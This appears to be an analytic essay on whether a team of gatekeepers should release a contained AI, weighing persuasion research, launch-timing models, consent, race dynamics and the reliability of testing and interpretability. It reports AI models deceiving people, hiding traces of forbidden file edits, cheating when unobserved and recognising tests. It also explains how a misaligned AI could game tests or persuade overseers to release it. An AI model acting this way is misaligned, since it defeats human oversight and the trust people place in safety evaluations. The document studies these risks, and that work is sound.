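In the Forethought assessment, Linch puts current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include building relationships, capturing attention and influencing crowds as well as winning arguments. Linch doubts that we see the widespread effects we might expect if AI persuades better than champion debaters. Linch accepts that AI outperforms experts in experiments but gives more weight to its apparently modest effects in the world, with moderate uncertainty.

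One of Linch's own examples suggests the opposite. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted comments by GPT-4o on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's users. In a test by OpenAI, raters had placed the model's written arguments at only about the 78th percentile. The Reddit comments included invented personal histories, such as a career as a trauma counsellor. Ethical rules usually prevent researchers from testing such lies, so ordinary experiments may underestimate how persuasive an unscrupulous AI could be.

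Attempts to use AI's persuasive ability in politics have had poor results so far. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that one campaign in the 2026 US midterms sent voters messages from an AI chatbot and only 1.7% replied. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. The election result is weak evidence, because many other things affect an election, but the reply rate clearly shows the difficulty of persuading people who won't talk to a chatbot.

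In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a general-purpose chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a very small amount. Other participants used an ordinary version and then had one conversation in which the chatbot argued openly against their view. This moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

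Part of the reason is that four in ten people in the secret group never came across the subject. But the views of those who did shifted only slightly more than those of the group as a whole, and people who were likely to hear more of the arguments were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained discussion. Participants also rated the secretly persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

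How this applies to the ten gatekeepers depends on what the AI does. If it slipped remarks about its own release into reports on drug trials, the experiment suggests that the gatekeepers' views would change very little and that they might well notice the remarks. If it discussed release with them openly, the laboratory results would be a better guide, because the gatekeepers would give it the attention that persuaders outside the laboratory struggle to get. Most voters ignore political chatbots, but the gatekeepers have to examine the case for release with care and will probably question the AI about it at length.

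### What changes with a team of forewarned experts

Unlike the listeners in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the ten know that they are talking to an AI and that it may try to influence them. Knowing that they are talking to an AI does not by itself seem to make people more guarded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model argued with people about everyday matters, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed it was a person, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. Engineers who built the AI may behave differently, since arguing with it is part of their job.

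An explicit warning helps more. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave some participants a short notice before they talked to an AI. It explained that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 people, the notice cut the change in their opinions by about half. Telling people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable further difference. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that about 15 minutes of role-play, in which people acted out the training of a language model, also made them harder to persuade. Their own ratings of how well they understood AI didn't explain the benefit, so a gatekeeper's confidence in their expertise may be a poor guide to how well they will resist. (Other researchers have tested AI advisers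 that warn people about manipulation.)

Half the effect remained after the warning, and the warnings concerned political opinions. Orchinik and Rand note that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs, and whether an AI is safe to release is largely a question of fact. The gatekeepers can test factual claims, but they would have to choose the tests, and the AI may be better than they are at explaining why a test it passed was the right one.

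Expertise also offers some protection, although the evidence is mixed. Costello and colleagues found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, as were people with more education, to a lesser extent. A team of AI engineers would score highly on both. But they may also trust an AI that has been right for months, and people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among listeners who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. But even these listeners were members of the public who knew something about a policy, and nobody in any of the experiments had spent a career on the subject.

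The evidence is thinnest for high-stakes decisions. People who lose nothing by changing their minds about housing policy may be far more careful when a mistake could be irreversible. Every AI in these experiments also argued because researchers had told it to. A contained AI might never try to persuade anyone, though Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code during a test in July 2026. *Persuasion Undermining Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) surveyed researchers and found little agreement about which persuasion risks matter most.

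An average shift is also a poor guide to a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a gatekeeper rates the case for release from 0 to 100 and will agree once the rating passes 50. If a warning halves the AI's usual effect, a conversation might move the rating by six or seven points. That would change the decision of someone who starts at 45 but not of someone who starts at 20. After months of good results, several of the ten gatekeepers may already be close to 50.

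## Could releasing the AI be the right choice for humanity?

An AI may win over a gatekeeper by manipulation, but it may also win by being right. People worked out serious arguments for release without any help from an AI, and the ten gatekeepers would have to answer them even if their own AI never raised the subject. The case runs like this:

1. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. An AI that was free to act could prevent many of these deaths, and they continue while it waits.
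2. The AI could also help to prevent other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.
3. A less careful rival may soon release a more dangerous AI, and the team's AI could stop it or limit the damage.
4. Release might itself cause a catastrophe, but the expected harm is smaller than the harm it would prevent.
5. Therefore the team should release the AI now.

About 170,000 people die each day, so waiting a month would lead to about five million more deaths if the AI could have prevented them all. These deaths would occur some years later, because new treatments need trials and factories, and a month's delay in release would make each treatment arrive a month late. The case for release is weaker than this figure suggests, because the ten can publish the AI's medical findings while it stays contained. They should count only the deaths it could prevent by acting freely but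 not by answering questions. The same applies to its advice on avoiding a war.

The premise that a less careful rival may release first has a long history. In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander (2015) imagined a race between two researchers. Dr. Good will test her AI until she is confident in it. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first, and wins any fair race because he skips the testing. Alexander was arguing against publishing AI designs, since Dr. Amoral could download them and switch the machine on while Dr. Good was still testing. A team with a finished AI might instead conclude that Dr. Good should release hers before Dr. Amoral catches up, but cutting her tests short would make her AI more dangerous and weaken the reason for preferring it to his.

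### Bostrom's model of when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom spent much of his career warning about human extinction, so his recent defence of accepting large risks surprised many readers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, and building superintelligence to a risky operation rather than a game of Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient, but the disease will if left untreated, so the sensible questions are whether to operate and when.

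He counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and sets aside the generations who might never exist if things go wrong. He has said that he would not endorse this view as the whole truth about ethics, but he thinks its implications are worth working out.

His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence at once with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If a successful launch gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching with a probability *x* of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if

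(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

Readers found the 97% figure alarming. One pointed out that a scheme certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would score the same. Bostrom replied that the simple model measures only life expectancy, not how the years are distributed, and that we may have reasons to judge deliberate killing differently from allowing a technology to proceed. His reply is fair, but it means nobody should treat 97% as a risk that a team may take.

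A choice between now and never also leaves out the option the ten are most likely to consider, which is waiting. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate now, *m₁* the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which the risk falls. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

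(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*).

Another month of safety work saves more expected life than that month's deaths take away only while the risk is above this level. Bostrom sets *m₀* at 2.5% a year, to match the 40 remaining years, and *m₁* at about 0.07%. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to about 19%, so a team that starts at 20% should wait only eight months.

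| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk at start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes the most sense when the risk is high and safety research reduces it steadily but slowly. Waiting is pointless if the research achieves almost nothing, and the wait is short if the research works very quickly.

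Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. When the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, caring less about the distant future lengthens the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again. If people value each extra year somewhat less than the one before, the best wait is 1.1 years.

The basic model overstates the harm of short delays. It gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8% of the world's eight billion people a year. Most people are young enough to have decades left, and a short delay harms only those who die during it. With 0.8% in the formula, the launch threshold falls from 19% to about 6%, and the eight-month wait becomes roughly ten years. These large changes support Bostrom's advice not to fixate on his exact numbers.

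### A brief pause once the AI exists

The ten gatekeepers' situation is closest to a later version of the model, in which the AI already exists and the team chooses how long to hold it back. Bostrom expects safety work to go unusually well at this stage, because researchers can study the real system and use its abilities in their work. He supposes they cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

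On these assumptions, the team should launch at once if the risk is 1%, pause for three and a half months if it is 5%, and pause for 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%. The best pause reaches 6.3 years only if the risk is 80% or more. The pauses tend to end where progress slows, because people keep dying at the same rate while each further month adds less safety. This result holds up fairly well if fewer people die during the pause. When Bostrom cut the death rate during the pause to 1 in 1,400 a year, the best pause at a 20% risk was still 1.3 years, though at 50% it grew to 6.3 years.

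He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should reach the capability quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment, when a month of safety work achieves the most. The ten have already reached the capability, so for them the advice is mainly to pause. It supports releasing the AI this week only if they think the risk is already very low.

The schedule of safety progress is a guess, because nobody has measured how fast such work would reduce the risk from a superhuman system. Bostrom also shows that a fixed launch date is a poor plan if the team can run tests. In his version with testing, an AI fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, and the best policy is to launch sooner after passes and later after failures. In one scenario the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.05, and in another they shorten it from 6.3 years to 4.23.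 But this version assumes that test results vary only by chance and that the AI does not manipulate them. Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that relying on real tests is circular if the AI can deceive its testers, because a team can trust a pass only if it already knows that the AI would not cheat.

### Risking everyone's life without asking

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds Bostrom's paper reckless and complains in *Full speed ahead!* that it never mentions consent. In an earlier essay, he imagined a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it starts to lift and asks the family in the back whether to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing them all. Any sane family would refuse. The driver at least asks everyone in the taxi, whereas the head of an AI company who releases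 a dangerous model has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives are at risk.

It is hard to say what asking humanity for consent would involve. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. If everyone on Earth had that right, one person could stop any project that affects the whole world, which Häggström concedes would be too much. He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He thinks getting it would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and nothing like that has happened.

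One reader of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that its surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that in surgery the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can inform that decision whoever makes it. He also expects the actual decision about superintelligence to come from processes that are far from ideal, and wants to know which way people should nudge them.

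A defender of release can also point out that refusal affects people without their consent. Somebody with a year to live has not agreed to wait, and Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. This is a difficulty for Häggström, because no choice open to the team has everyone's consent. But the team can end a wrongful delay while most people are still alive, whereas it may be unable to reverse a release.

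Under this objection, even a unanimous vote by the ten gatekeepers doesn't settle whether they have the right to release the AI, because they haven't asked the other people it would put at risk.

Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's model reflects what people want. He thinks the average person, offered a thousand-year life in exchange for some chance that AI kills everyone in 2030, would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance, though he cites no survey for this. Bostrom allows for caution about gambling with one's life, using a typical figure from health economics, and this only modestly lengthens the waits in his model. But that figure is based on lives of ordinary length and may not apply to a bet on living 35 times as long.

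Many people also care about what happens after they die. One reader re-ran Bostrom's basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. In the case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and those who waited could still expect 1,008 more years of life. This shows that Bostrom's short waits depend heavily on excluding such concerns, but it does not refute him, because he excluded them deliberately.

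Häggström also warns that a risk a team considers acceptable for one release can add up over many. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction in return for AI's help against other dangers. If developers applied that limit to each new model separately, 35 releases would bring the total risk to slightly more than half. The ten therefore need to know whether they are judging the only release or one of many.

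### Rivals, races and a halt

A team that accepts all of this may still say it has no choice, because a rival will release something worse. Governments make a similar argument for racing to build superintelligence first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this argument is undermined by its own assumptions. A state has reason to race only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and governments understand this.

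If both things are true, rival governments will see the project as a threat to their existence and may attack its data centres before it is finished. A machine powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed state would also be disastrous for its makers if they lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, whoever commanded the machine could probably override their own country's democratic institutions.

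Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Governments in a trust dilemma can therefore avoid a race by finding a way to check on each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a model of two competing states. Once catastrophic risk passes a certain level, which depends on the gap between their capabilities, self-interest alone makes pausing a state's best response to its rival.

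Bostrom's side can reply that agreements fail. He lists ways one could leave the world worse off: a party cheats in secret, the work moves to less scrupulous countries, or an exemption for national security hands the technology to the military. Katzke and Futerman's argument is also of limited use to a team that already has its AI, because the team could agree that the race was a mistake and still not know what to do near the end of it. But if the team's AI is powerful enough to stop a rival's, one part of the argument still applies, which is that losing control of the AI could be as bad as losing the race.

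The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants governments to halt the race altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs, restrict research leading towards superintelligence, and monitor the world's stocks of AI chips. The halt could last for decades, until developers could build superintelligence safely.

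They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since in fields such as nuclear power we take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. They admit that a halt would give up benefits, cost industry money and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They also accept that the agreement must cover everyone. They estimate that if America paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

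At a 10% risk, Bostrom and MIRI give opposite advice. Under Bostrom's basic model, immediate launch is best unless safety work would cut the risk by at least a fifth each year. His defenders can say that the comparison with nuclear power is misleading, because delaying a power station doesn't leave people to die of old age. They can add that surgeons do operate at a 10% risk when the disease is more dangerous. MIRI's side can answer that an operation risks one patient, not the whole species. Better estimates of the risk would not end this part of the dispute, because it is about values.

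Some of Bostrom's worries about a long halt are practical. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the halt, making progress dangerously sudden when it ended. Enforcement might require a worldwide system of control, and a temporary ban might become permanent because each generation of officials preferred to leave the decision to the next. He is more favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no treaty and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but it can last only as long as the lead, which Bostrom put at a few months.

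Neither Bostrom nor MIRI's researchers defend permanent refusal. MIRI's halt is a very long delay, and Bostrom's pause is a short one.

### Release, refuse or delay

Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing the AI now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that never releasing it carries a 15% risk because there may eventually be a war, a pandemic or a rival's AI that the team's AI would have prevented. If these were the only options, the team should release it.

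Now suppose the team can wait a year. The delay adds a 1% risk of catastrophe, but safety work during the year cuts the risk from release to 5%. Humanity's chance of surviving both the delay and the release is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%.

| Choice | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---:|
| Release now | 10% |
| Refuse permanently | 15% |
| Delay a year, then release | about 6% |

Delay beats both alternatives by a wide margin. It would lose to immediate release only if the year of waiting carried a risk above about 5.3%, which is the fall in the release risk divided by the chance of surviving the later release (0.05 / 0.95). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) states the general rule that a developer should pause for a month when doing so reduces later hazards by more than the hazard of waiting.

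The halving of the risk is an assumption, but not an extreme one by Bostrom's standards. On his schedule for a team that already has its AI, a 10% risk would fall to about 5% in 1.3 years.

Deaths from ageing and disease do not change the answer. Over a year they add about 0.8% to the average person's chance of dying, so even if a released AI would have prevented all of them, the figure for delay would rise only from about 6% to 6.7%. Other catastrophes do not change the answer either, if they are about as likely in one year as in the next. If the 15% risk of permanent refusal were spread evenly over 15 years, it would take five years of waiting for the risk to reach 5.3%.

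These are strong arguments against refusing for ever, since small yearly losses add up to enormous ones. They are much weaker against waiting a year, because the losses have barely begun to add up and safety work is most productive then. A gatekeeper can therefore accept that millions are dying and that humanity may not survive without the AI's help, and still vote to wait.

This result would be reversed only if the next few months were unusually dangerous, most likely because of a rival. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a rival releases its own AI during the year, and a 30% chance that such a release would cause a catastrophe. Delaying then carries an extra 6% risk, which raises its total risk to about 11.6%, so releasing the team's AI immediately looks better at 10%.

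But that comparison assumes that the team's AI would stop the rival's. If it would make no difference, the rival's 6% risk also applies to immediate release, raising the total risk to 15.4%, and delay is again the better choice. With these numbers, immediate release is better only if it removes at least 70% of the danger from the rival. To do that, the AI would need great power over what other people build, which is one of the main reasons to fear releasing it.

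The team may also have options that fall between full release and doing nothing. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the decision to hold back an AI's weights when adversaries may obtain a substitute anyway. It allows for giving selected defenders early access, so that they are not left unprepared while the weights are held back. The ten could similarly keep the AI contained while it helps secure hospitals and power grids against a rival's AI, with people checking its work.

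A team that keeps choosing delay must also be able to stop delaying. Suppose the risk of release has fallen to 5%, and another year of work would bring it only to 4.5%. If that year again adds 1% of risk from waiting, the total is about 5.5%, so the team should release the AI. Bostrom compares a team tempted to keep waiting to a swimmer who fully intends to get into the cold water, but not today. The ten could guard against this temptation by deciding in advance how fast the risk must keep falling to justify another month of delay.

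The case for releasing the AI now therefore depends mostly on the rival premise, which combines four claims that must all be true: the rival is close, its AI would be more dangerous than the team's, releasing the team's AI would prevent most of the harm, and no agreement or narrower use of the AI could do the same. The ten can investigate some of these claims by asking governments, outside experts and the rival itself. If most of the evidence comes from the AI, they have only as much reason to accept the premise as they have to trust the AI's estimates.

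## What is the AI's own case for release worth as evidence?

Suppose the contained AI tells the ten gatekeepers, "Release me and I will save lives." Before it spoke, they thought there was a 30% chance that it was safe, meaning it had the aims they intended. They should update that estimate using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a safe AI would say this divided by the probability that a misaligned one would.

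A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7, and the team updates by multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio. A safe AI would probably ask for release because it wants to cure people, and a misaligned AI would probably ask too, because it can't pursue its own aims while contained. If each would say these words 95% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the team's odds should stay at 3 to 7.

An AI's request for release could even count against it. A safe AI might worry, as its developers do, that something had gone wrong in its training, and advise them to wait. If a safe AI would press for release 60% of the time and a misaligned one 95%, hearing an AI press for release should lower the team's estimate of the chance that it is safe, from 30% to about 21%. The team couldn't rely on this for long, because a misaligned AI that guessed their reasoning would ask to stay contained, and it would again sound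 like a safe one.

A longer and better argument has the same weakness if a misaligned AI could write it just as well. In the persuasion experiments, false claims persuaded listeners about as much as true ones, so an argument's persuasiveness is a poor sign of the speaker's honesty.

### When talk carries information

Economists call this kind of message cheap talk, because the speaker loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker who wants something slightly different. In their model the speaker never credibly reports the exact truth, only a range that contains it. The ranges narrow as the two sides' interests converge. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Cheap Talk*, an MIT lecture, that a speaker who always wants the listener to say yes can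 convey nothing about whether yes is the right answer.

Suppose the team has settled on eventual release and needs only to decide how much longer to test. The best length is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months, and the AI knows what it is. The AI wants nearly the same thing as the team, but would always prefer to be released two months sooner. If the team believed whatever number the AI gave, the AI would subtract two months from the true one. The team would learn to add the two months back, the AI would subtract more, and exact numbers would become worthless.

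If each side's loss grows with the square of the error, the most the AI can credibly reveal is whether the answer is above or below ten months. The team then waits 11 months if it is above and 5 if it is below. When the true answer is exactly ten, the AI would like eight, which is equally far from 5 and 11, so it has no reason to lie whether the answer is above or below ten. An AI that wanted to be out three or more months early couldn't credibly tell the team anything.

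In this example the AI is most informative when it admits that it needs nearly another year, because that costs it something. (A patient AI might make such an admission to earn trust it could use later, which a model of a single conversation leaves out.)

Even a speaker who only wants a yes can sometimes be believed about details. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who doesn't care which one the buyer takes. The seller can honestly say which is better, which raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. The ten might learn from their AI which of two release plans has fewer security holes. But if the AI even slightly preferred one plan, that preference could decide its answer, and the team would have no way to tell.

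### What a working cure proves

The team can check some of what the AI tells them, so not all of it is cheap talk. A simple program can check every step of a mathematical proof, and doctors can test a drug in a trial. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk as one end of a range and verifiable disclosure as the other, where a speaker can hold facts back but can't lie about them. The team can guard against withheld facts by assuming the worst about any result the AI fails to report, provided they know the result exists.

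Checking the AI's claims against the team's existing data is a weaker test than running a new trial. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, imagine a risky treatment that helps 40% of patients and harms the rest. The doctors know this overall figure, and they give an AI a new measurement that happens to separate the two groups perfectly. A misaligned AI could report that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. That also works out at 40% overall, so it agrees with everything the doctors know, and they would treat exactly the patients whom the treatment harms.

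Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many people the AI's advice can affect. If only a quarter of patients need treatment, and the AI receives a measurement that separates 1% of patients from the other 99%, it can cause wrong treatment for at most 1%. The limit also reduces how much good an honest AI can do.

The AI's intentions are harder to check, because no trial can test the claim "I will not harm you once I am free" before the AI is free. Checking its other claims doesn't settle the question. Both a safe AI and a misaligned one would find a real cure, the first because it wants to help and the second because a cure is its best argument for release. A successful trial is very strong evidence that the AI can design drugs, but its likelihood ratio for good aims is close to 1, so even a hundred cures would leave the team's estimate near 30%.

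The ratio may be slightly above 1, since some misaligned AIs would be too impatient or careless to do years of honest work. The cures also give the team more reason to expect great benefits if the AI is safe and great harm if it isn't, because an AI that can design a drug nobody else thought of can probably design a poison.

### When the persuader chooses the tests

The ten might therefore stop listening to arguments and look only at test results. But somebody has to choose the tests, and a persuader who chooses them can gain a lot without lying.

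*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who chooses which investigations to run and must by law report every result to a judge. The same numbers fit a release decision in which the team thinks the AI is safe with probability 30% and will release it if that rises to 50%. A persuader, who might be the AI or a colleague eager to launch, wants the AI released whether or not it is safe.

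A perfect test would pass every safe AI and no misaligned ones, so the persuader would win approval 30% of the time. The persuader does better with a test that passes every safe AI and three in seven of the misaligned ones. Of 100 AIs in this position, all 30 safe ones and 30 of the 70 misaligned ones would pass. An AI that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being safe, which is just enough for approval. The persuader wins approval 60% of the time, and half of the AIs approved are misaligned.

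The team reasons correctly. It knows that the test is lenient and that the persuader picked it for that reason. The persuader has arranged for the team's belief to rise to 50%, just enough to convince it, in 60 cases and to fall to zero in the other 40. The average is still the 30% the team started with.

The team can fight back by asking for more. In general the persuader's success rate is the starting probability divided by the bar.

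| Team releases at | Approved per 100 | Of those, misaligned |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 70% | 43 | 13 |
| 90% | 33 | 3 |
| 99% | 30 | fewer than 1 |

Raising the bar from 50% to 90% cuts approvals to about 33%, and a tenth of those are wrong. The team loses no safe AIs by doing this, because the persuader prefers 33 approvals in 100 to none and will supply the stricter test.

At the lower bar, the tests may not help the team in the least. Suppose it considers a wrong release and a wrong refusal equally bad, so that 50% is the natural bar. If it refused every AI untested, it would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the persuader's soft test it rightly releases 30 and rightly refuses 40, which is again 70. If it insists on 90% instead, it is right in about 97. The team has to mean it, though. If the persuader expects the gatekeepers to give in when their confidence reaches 60%,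 it has no reason to run the stricter test. (For a real release, where a mistake may be irreversible, the natural bar is far above 50% anyway.)

These results depend above all on the assumption that the persuader is committed to reporting truthfully. The team must know which tests the persuader ran and hear every outcome. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that registered drug trials come close to this, because researchers must file the design before they enrol any patients. The ten could do something similar by listing every test in advance and running it on equipment the AI can't reach. If the AI can alter or hide the outcomes, this protection disappears. *Bayesian Persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2022) suggested that the model might help people learn from persuasive AI. Eric Neyman replied that the much bigger challenge is getting the AI to tell the truth, which is an assumption of the model.

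The model also assumes that the persuader controls all the new evidence, can make a test as strict or as soft as it likes, and doesn't know the answer when choosing the test. These assumptions fit an eager colleague better than an AI that may know its own aims. An AI that knew it was safe would have little to lose by proposing the hardest fair test, so the team should be suspicious of an AI that argues for an easier one.

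Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no persuader without this commitment can do better against a listener who reasons perfectly, so 60% is the ceiling for a perfectly rational team with a 50% bar. The AI could exceed 60% with a team of ten tired people who can be flattered, rushed or misled.

### Tests the AI may recognise

The team could choose the tests itself. A good behavioural test gives a misaligned AI a chance to misbehave and records whether it does. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, calculate what such tests are worth under different assumptions. In their example, a company gives a coding AI 1,000 tests and will use it 10,000 times if it passes them all.

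A misaligned AI that planted a security flaw in 1% of its work, whether or not anyone was watching, would almost never pass 1,000 tests. If an AI did pass them all, a company that began with even odds of misalignment could conclude that the chance was below 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned AI that can always recognise a test will behave perfectly until the company starts using it. Aligned and misaligned AIs would then both pass, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the company learns nothing about the AI's aims from the tests.

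If the AI can't tell tests from real work at all, it risks being caught in a test whenever it plants a flaw. Kovařík and colleagues find that, if good behaviour gains it nothing, it does best by planting a flaw about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing the tests and, if it passes, plants about ten flaws in real use. For our ten gatekeepers, a pass would raise the probability that the AI is safe from 30% to about 54%. That is useful evidence, but far weaker than one might expect from a thousand clean results. Even if ten flaws in 10,000 pieces of code are tolerable, a single misuse of the power to act unsupervised may not be.

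More tests don't always help, because an AI that expects an unmistakable sign when it enters the real world can behave well until it sees one. Release would give the team's AI such a sign, since it would be moving real money and reaching machines the team had never let it access.

AI developers already have to deal with models that recognise tests. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of one set of tests on its Claude Haiku 4.5 model. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, so the company didn't trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real emergency. Constantin (2026) reports the same problem outside the US in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

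Counting such remarks understates how often models suspect a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that models which don't reason in writing before they answer mention tests less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest they are unaware. Researchers who examined the internal workings of Anthropic's Mythos Preview found unspoken suspicion of a test in about 29% of transcripts, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Developers can't easily remove this awareness by skipping a late stage of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tracks it through successive versions of one model family and finds it already present before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

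The likelihood ratio depends on whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model, in a setting that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. When the instructions began by mentioning that this was a benchmark measuring how agents behave, it cheated 7% of the time. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

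By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied at OpenAI did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results a lot if the explanation was correct and worsened them a lot if it was wrong. The sentence peralice added gave away some of the purpose, which may be why it worked. An AI clever enough to work out what the ten hope to see may therefore be able to show it to them, even if it is never told that it is being tested.

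In Anthropic's automated audit of its Mythos 5.2 model, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company reports neither how much the model's behaviour changed nor in which direction. A gatekeeper needs this information most, because without it nobody can work out how much a good result should count.

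### Looking inside the AI

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a network to find out what it represents while it works. This evidence is attractive because the AI doesn't choose what it shows the way it chooses what to write.

Examining a model's internal states has already exposed things that the written record concealed. An early version of Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit a file it wasn't supposed to touch, then removed the traces and called this harmless tidying. Transformer reports that internal signals linked to concealment were active at the time, and that a tool for translating internal states into words labelled the step a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic believed that the model was trying to finish its assigned task by forbidden means and had no hidden goal of its own. The final version behaved better. In June 2026, Anthropic described a similar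 pattern in Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless actions while internal signs showed that it recognised them as violations.

An alarm from such a tool is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it raises an alarm for 60% of misaligned AIs and 5% of safe ones. If the team put the chance that the AI is safe at 30%, an alarm would cut that estimate to about 3%, while a clean result would raise it only to about 50%. If the AI had also passed the thousand indistinguishable tests, multiplying the two likelihood ratios would bring the estimate to about 73%. That calculation assumes that an AI able to beat one check is no more likely than any other to beat the second, but a more capable AI is probably better at beating both.

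The AI may also know that people are examining its internal states. Kovařík and colleagues think it might learn to disguise these as well as its behaviour, though they expect this to be harder. They warn that if developers penalise an AI in training whenever the tool detects deceptive thoughts, the AI might learn only to hide them. The ten should therefore keep at least one tool that they have never used in training.

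### Debate before a human judge

A team that can't find the flaw in an AI's argument might ask another AI to find it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute.

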